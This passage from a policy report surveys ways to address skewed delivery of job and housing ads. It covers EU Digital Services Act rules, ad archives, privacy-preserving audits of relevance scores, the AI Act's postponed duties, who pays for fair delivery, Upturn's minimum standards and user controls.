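Trump's order also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state bans on disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal those bans. The government would have to persuade a court that they conflict with the Constitution or federal law, or get Congress to override them.

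## Rules on access, responsibility and cost

Governments can act on skewed delivery by setting rules on who may inspect a platform, who is responsible for the results and who bears the cost, without changing the formula that ranks ads. The EU has passed the broadest laws of this kind, but regulators don't appear to have enforced them against the skewed delivery of opportunity ads. Most of the other measures are proposals that no platform has tried.

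### The EU ban on using sensitive data

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on the duties of online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA bans platforms from targeting ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation.

The ban has changed at least one product. Civil society groups complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target users by the groups they had joined, which might reveal such traits. LinkedIn removed the option in Europe in 2024 after questions from the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms.

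The ban does less to address ad delivery. It doesn't cover sex and age, the traits at issue in the Dutch and French complaints about job ads, because they don't count as sensitive data. Deleting ethnicity from a platform's data also wouldn't stop its models from picking up behavior that varies with ethnicity, just as Facebook's Special Ad Audiences picked up behavior that varied with race.

### Public ad archives

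The largest platforms must also keep a searchable public archive of the ads they show. It has to include who paid for each ad, the main targeting settings and how many people saw it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for defects in its ad archive and for obstructing researchers. TikTok settled a similar complaint by making binding commitments to improve its archive.

An archive is better at exposing bad targeting than skewed delivery. Anyone can see if an employer excluded people over 55, but the DSA doesn't require platforms to publish the sex or ethnicity of the people who saw an ad. Meta's archive does give age and sex for ads in the EU, but if 70% of the people who saw a job ad were men, a researcher would still need to know the makeup of the eligible audience to tell how much of that came from skewed delivery.

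*Increasing Fairness in Targeted Advertising* (Eren, Hondrich et al., 2021) proposes a more specialized archive, a "job ads library" that would publish each ad's targeting settings and resulting audience. It would cover any platform with more than a million monthly users, including job sites. Researchers could then compare thousands of real ads for mechanics and receptionists instead of paying to run a few of their own.

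### Risk assessments and outside auditors

Each year, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including the right not to face discrimination. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay an outside firm to audit their compliance. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) cites one such audit, KPMG's 2024 report on TikTok. An auditor may hesitate to criticize the platform that pays it, and the same concern applies to the reviewer Meta paid under its US settlement.

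The closest the Commission has come to ruling on ad delivery is a case about scam ads. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, it said that Meta hadn't properly assessed the severity or probability of the risk from these ads and had left the problem largely unchanged through four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue, about $12 billion based on 2025 figures.

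This case shows that the Commission is willing to reject a platform's own account of the risks in its advertising, but the process is slow. The Commission opened the investigation in April 2024. Skewed delivery would be harder to prove, because the DSA sets no limit on how far an ad's audience may differ from its eligible audience.

The Commission has had other priorities. Sarah K (2026) of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, highlights children's safety and addictive design in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. In November 2026, Meta accepted binding commitments to make illegal content easier to report. People will be able to reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). That should help people who see a scam ad, but it doesn't help people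 who never see a job ad, since they can't report it.

### Researchers' access to data

Under the DSA, researchers approved by a national regulator can ask the largest platforms for data that isn't public, if they need it to study risks to society in the EU. The procedure for these requests took effect in October 2025. The same month, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get even public data. No published study of opportunity ads appears to have used the new procedure.

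A US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would create similar access to platforms with at least 25 million monthly users. Its sponsors formally introduced it in December 2022, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. US lawmakers also have less freedom to regulate ad delivery. Singh made only limited recommendations to them because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to tell platforms what content to allow. The First Amendment objection is weaker for job ads than for political speech, since in 1973 the Supreme Court let the government stop a newspaper from sorting job ads by sex.

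### Audits with the platform's help

Neither law specifies how a platform should let researchers test its algorithms without exposing users' data or its own trade secrets. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) propose a method in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*. It tests the platform's relevance scores, which predict how likely each user is to respond to an ad, and has four steps:

1. The auditor uploads an ad and a list of people for each group, such as qualified men and qualified women.
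2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each person, holding conditions such as the time of day constant.
3. The platform counts how many people fall into each range of scores, adds random noise to the counts and sends them to the auditor.
4. The auditor checks whether the groups' scores differ.

For a job ad, the researchers use a version of equality of opportunity that looks at people who are qualified for the job instead of people who would click. For every range of scores, it requires:

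P(score in this range | qualified man) = P(score in this range | qualified woman)

In practice, the auditor allows a small gap. Suppose 300 of 1,000 qualified men get a high score, compared with 250 of 1,000 qualified women. The gap is 5 percentage points. The noise comes from differential privacy, which Meta also uses for its compliance counts. A setting called ε controls the amount:

average size of the noise in each count = 1 ÷ ε

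With ε = 0.1, each count would be off by 10 people on average, or 1 percentage point, so the auditor could still see most of the gap. Adding or removing any one person would change the probability of a given result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 11%.

With noise added, the auditor needs a larger sample to be equally confident in the result. Imana and colleagues calculate that the sample would have to be about four times as large under typical settings, and at most 6.34 times. Repeated tests on the same people reveal more about them, so auditors would also have to limit the number of tests or add more noise to each.

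The greatest advantage of auditing relevance scores is that it leaves out the auction. In a paired-ad audit, a difference in the overall strength of two ads can look like a difference in how the platform treats men and women. Relevance scores don't depend on rival bids, so they would show directly whether the platform predicts more interest from men. For the same reason, auditing them would miss competitive spillover.

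The auditor also has to trust the platform to run the same algorithm that it uses for real ads. Imana and colleagues argue that the penalties for cheating would deter most companies, citing Volkswagen's punishment for violating emissions rules. But Volkswagen's cars had passed official tests for years before outside researchers measured their emissions on the road. Paired-ad audits could provide a similar outside check, since they measure who actually sees an ad.

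The researchers worked out the method and its costs in theory. They haven't yet tried it with a platform.

### Measuring race while protecting privacy

Detecting racial skew requires some information about people's race, but collecting that information creates a risk of leaks or misuse. Platforms have cited this risk as a reason to share less. Facebook, for example, has said that EU privacy law limits what it can give researchers.

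The conflict between privacy and audit access is much less severe for totals than for individual records. An auditor needs to know only how many people in each group saw an ad, not who they were. In their 2021 audit of job ads, Imana and colleagues asked platforms to publish more of these totals and to replace improvised privacy measures with more rigorous ones, such as differential privacy. LinkedIn hid locations with few viewers, which made many impressions unusable in that audit. Adding a little noise to each count would have protected those viewers while losing less information.

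But someone still has to know each person's group. There are several ways to find out:

- **Users tell the platform.** This is the most accurate method for those who answer, but many people may not want to give Meta their race.
- **The platform estimates it.** This covers almost everyone, as Meta's system for US housing ads does, but errors can hide skew.
- **An outside auditor recruits volunteers.** The platform then doesn't have to collect or estimate anyone's race, but volunteers may differ from other users.

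Platform-supported audits could use the third method, which seems the safest for occasional testing. The platform might still guess what the people on a list have in common, because the auditor uploads each group as a separate list. The method also can't correct delivery from day to day, because that requires information about the audience of every ad.

### The AI Act's rules for job ads

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that place targeted job ads, as Baumann and colleagues point out. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias and make human oversight possible. The Act also lets them process sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which removes one legal obstacle to measuring skew by ethnicity.

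None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but that June the EU adopted amendments that postponed them. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for systems on this list. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties stayed the same.

One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the standards that explain how to comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on how companies should manage quality. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments merely bought time.

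The Act may also cover less of ad delivery than its wording suggests:

- The list mentions ads for jobs but not for housing, credit or education.
- It covers systems intended for recruitment, and Meta could argue that its delivery system is a general tool for all kinds of ads. That argument would be awkward for a company that asks advertisers to label job ads and applies special rules to them.
- Systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Meta updates its models often, but regulators would have to decide which changes count.

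### Who should pay for fair delivery

In a test by Imana and colleagues, Meta's Variance Reduction System raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by about 12%. Suppose an employer would normally spend $1,000 to reach 50,000 people, and fair delivery raises that price by 12%. The table shows what happens depending on who pays the increase.

| Who bears the cost | Employer pays | People reached | Platform's discount |
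|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary delivery) | $1,000 | 50,000 | None |
| Users | $1,000 | About 44,600 | None |
| Employer | $1,120 | 50,000 | None |
| Platform | $1,000 | 50,000 | $120 |

Most campaigns have a fixed budget, so by default users bear the cost because fewer of them see the ad. This is the worst arrangement for accountability, since the 5,400 people who miss the ad don't know they missed it. Charging the employer keeps the ad's reach the same, but small employers may be unable to pay, and the charge penalizes employers for skew they didn't choose and can't correct.

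There is a good case for making the platform pay for fairness, because it designs the system and is the only party that can lower the cost. Every improvement would then save Meta money, whereas it has little reason to look for a better method if employers or users pay, even though splitting the budget between groups usually reached more people for less money in the outside test.

Baumann and colleagues point out that a platform could still pass the cost on to advertisers unless regulation specifically prevents it. A ban on higher prices for job ads might not be enough, because a platform could raise all its prices slightly or stop accepting job ads.

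A regulator would also need to know what ordinary delivery would have cost, which makes a discount as hard to check as a rule that fixes the number of impressions. The platform could estimate this by leaving the correction off for a small random share of ads, much as Meta compared its system with ordinary delivery in 2023. No platform appears to have tried such a discount. The survey on Spanish speakers and food assistance found broad support for balance at some cost, but it had no question about whether the platform should pay.

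### Upturn's minimum standards

In June 2025, Ebadolahi, writing for the nonprofit Upturn, set out minimum standards for future remedies. The standards would apply to ads for housing, jobs, credit, insurance, education and health care, and would cover every legally protected trait. The table compares the more specific standards with Meta's system.

| Upturn's standard | Meta's Variance Reduction System |
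|---|---|
| Balance reach, not impressions | Balances impressions |
| Cover large campaigns as well as small ones | Could meet its targets without correcting the largest campaigns |
| Avoid leveling down | Sometimes reduced reach in both groups |
| Tell advertisers the cost and keep it as low as possible | Raised costs more than seems necessary |
| Set goals that don't depend on past ad delivery | Bases its goal on the ads that eligible users recently saw |
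| Give auditors the data they need | Doesn't give outsiders enough data for a full audit |
| Ask users which opportunity ads they want | Doesn't ask |

The fifth standard addresses how past differences in ad exposure carry over into housing ads. If women recently saw fewer ads than men, Meta's system is designed to show them fewer housing ads too, even if the platform's own decisions contributed to the difference. Counting each eligible person once would avoid this.

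Some of the standards conflict. Covering every protected trait would require data on religion and disability, which platforms mostly lack and many users would rather not share. Acting on users' preferences could also prevent equal reach if more men than women ask for ads about mechanic jobs. Ebadolahi doesn't say which standard should take priority or how large a remaining gap would be acceptable. The standards are a good checklist for negotiating the next settlement, but a court would need numbers to enforce them.

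### Letting users choose

Eren and colleagues would give users more control over the relevance of their ads. New users would see non-personalized ads unless they opted in. Those who did could set the strength of personalization from 0, where ads are random, to 100. They would also choose which facts about themselves the platform could use. A job seeker might let it use their education and work experience but not the pages they follow.

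The platform also couldn't use the behavior of similar people to predict what a user wants. This would stop it from showing a woman fewer mechanic ads because other women rarely click on them. But it would also rule out the way most prediction models learn, so the platform would probably need simpler rules to match people to jobs. Eren and colleagues didn't build or test such a system.

A Dutch case shows how easily a platform can weaken a choice that the law guarantees. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiles of their users. Meta offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but switched people back to the recommended one after they closed the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued. According to *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025), the District Court of Amsterdam ruled on October 2, 2025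 that the constant resetting was an illegal "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's ability to choose freely.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent for users in the Netherlands. The penalty for missing the deadline was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta earned that much from advertising about every 15 minutes in 2025. The ruling came from a fast-track procedure and covers the order of posts in the feed. It doesn't change how Meta chooses ads, but the same reasoning could help users whose ad settings are hard to find or keep resetting.

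Outsiders could also check whether platforms respect these choices. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes that an auditor compare what a platform shows a user with a baseline feed for that user. The auditor would need only the algorithm's inputs and outputs, and could use invented users to protect real ones.

User controls have limits even when they work. Many people never change their settings, and people whom employers have long kept out of a field may not think to ask for ads about it. User controls also do little about competitive spillover. If a woman asked to see more job ads, her request wouldn't help a job ad beat a higher bidder unless the platform raised the ad's total value, and someone would have to pay for that.

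### What employers and landlords can do

Discrimination law already applies to employers and landlords, but they can't correct skew that they can't see. They can still influence it by labeling their ads correctly, since Meta's system corrects only labeled ads, by choosing pictures that don't suggest one group, and by picking a goal closer to applications than to clicks. Audits support the advice about pictures, but the evidence on goals comes mainly from one state agency's campaign.

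Eren and colleagues propose giving advertisers a forecast of their audience's sex, age and ethnicity before an ad runs. The forecast would be rough because the audience depends on which other ads are running at the time. An advertiser could also use the forecast to find settings that exclude a group, so platforms would have to record the settings each advertiser tried.

Developers in many US federal housing programs have a stronger duty. Rules dating from the 1970s require them to identify the groups least likely to apply and make a plan to reach them, for example through community organizations. The developer is therefore responsible for the audience as a whole, whichever channels the ads go through. The government proposed repealing these rules in 2025.

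### Listings outside the auction

Employers can also post jobs in places where no auction determines who sees them. Many US federal contractors must list most of their openings with a state employment service, under a rule meant to help veterans find work. In Europe, national employment services share vacancies through EURES, a public website. Facebook agreed in 2019 to build a searchable page of housing ads, which serves a similar purpose.

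These listings already exist, and they avoid both causes of skew if they sort openings by something neutral, such as date or distance. A job board that recommends openings can reintroduce the skew, as the study of Chinese job boards found. Listings also reach only people who are looking, while much of an ad's value is that it can reach a cashier who would make a good mechanic but has never searched for the job.

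A public listing can reduce the harm from unfair ad delivery, but it can't replace fair delivery. A woman who doesn't see an ad for a mechanic's job can still find the opening if the employer has to list it publicly. Listing the job would cost the employer little, and the platform would lose revenue only if employers bought fewer ads.
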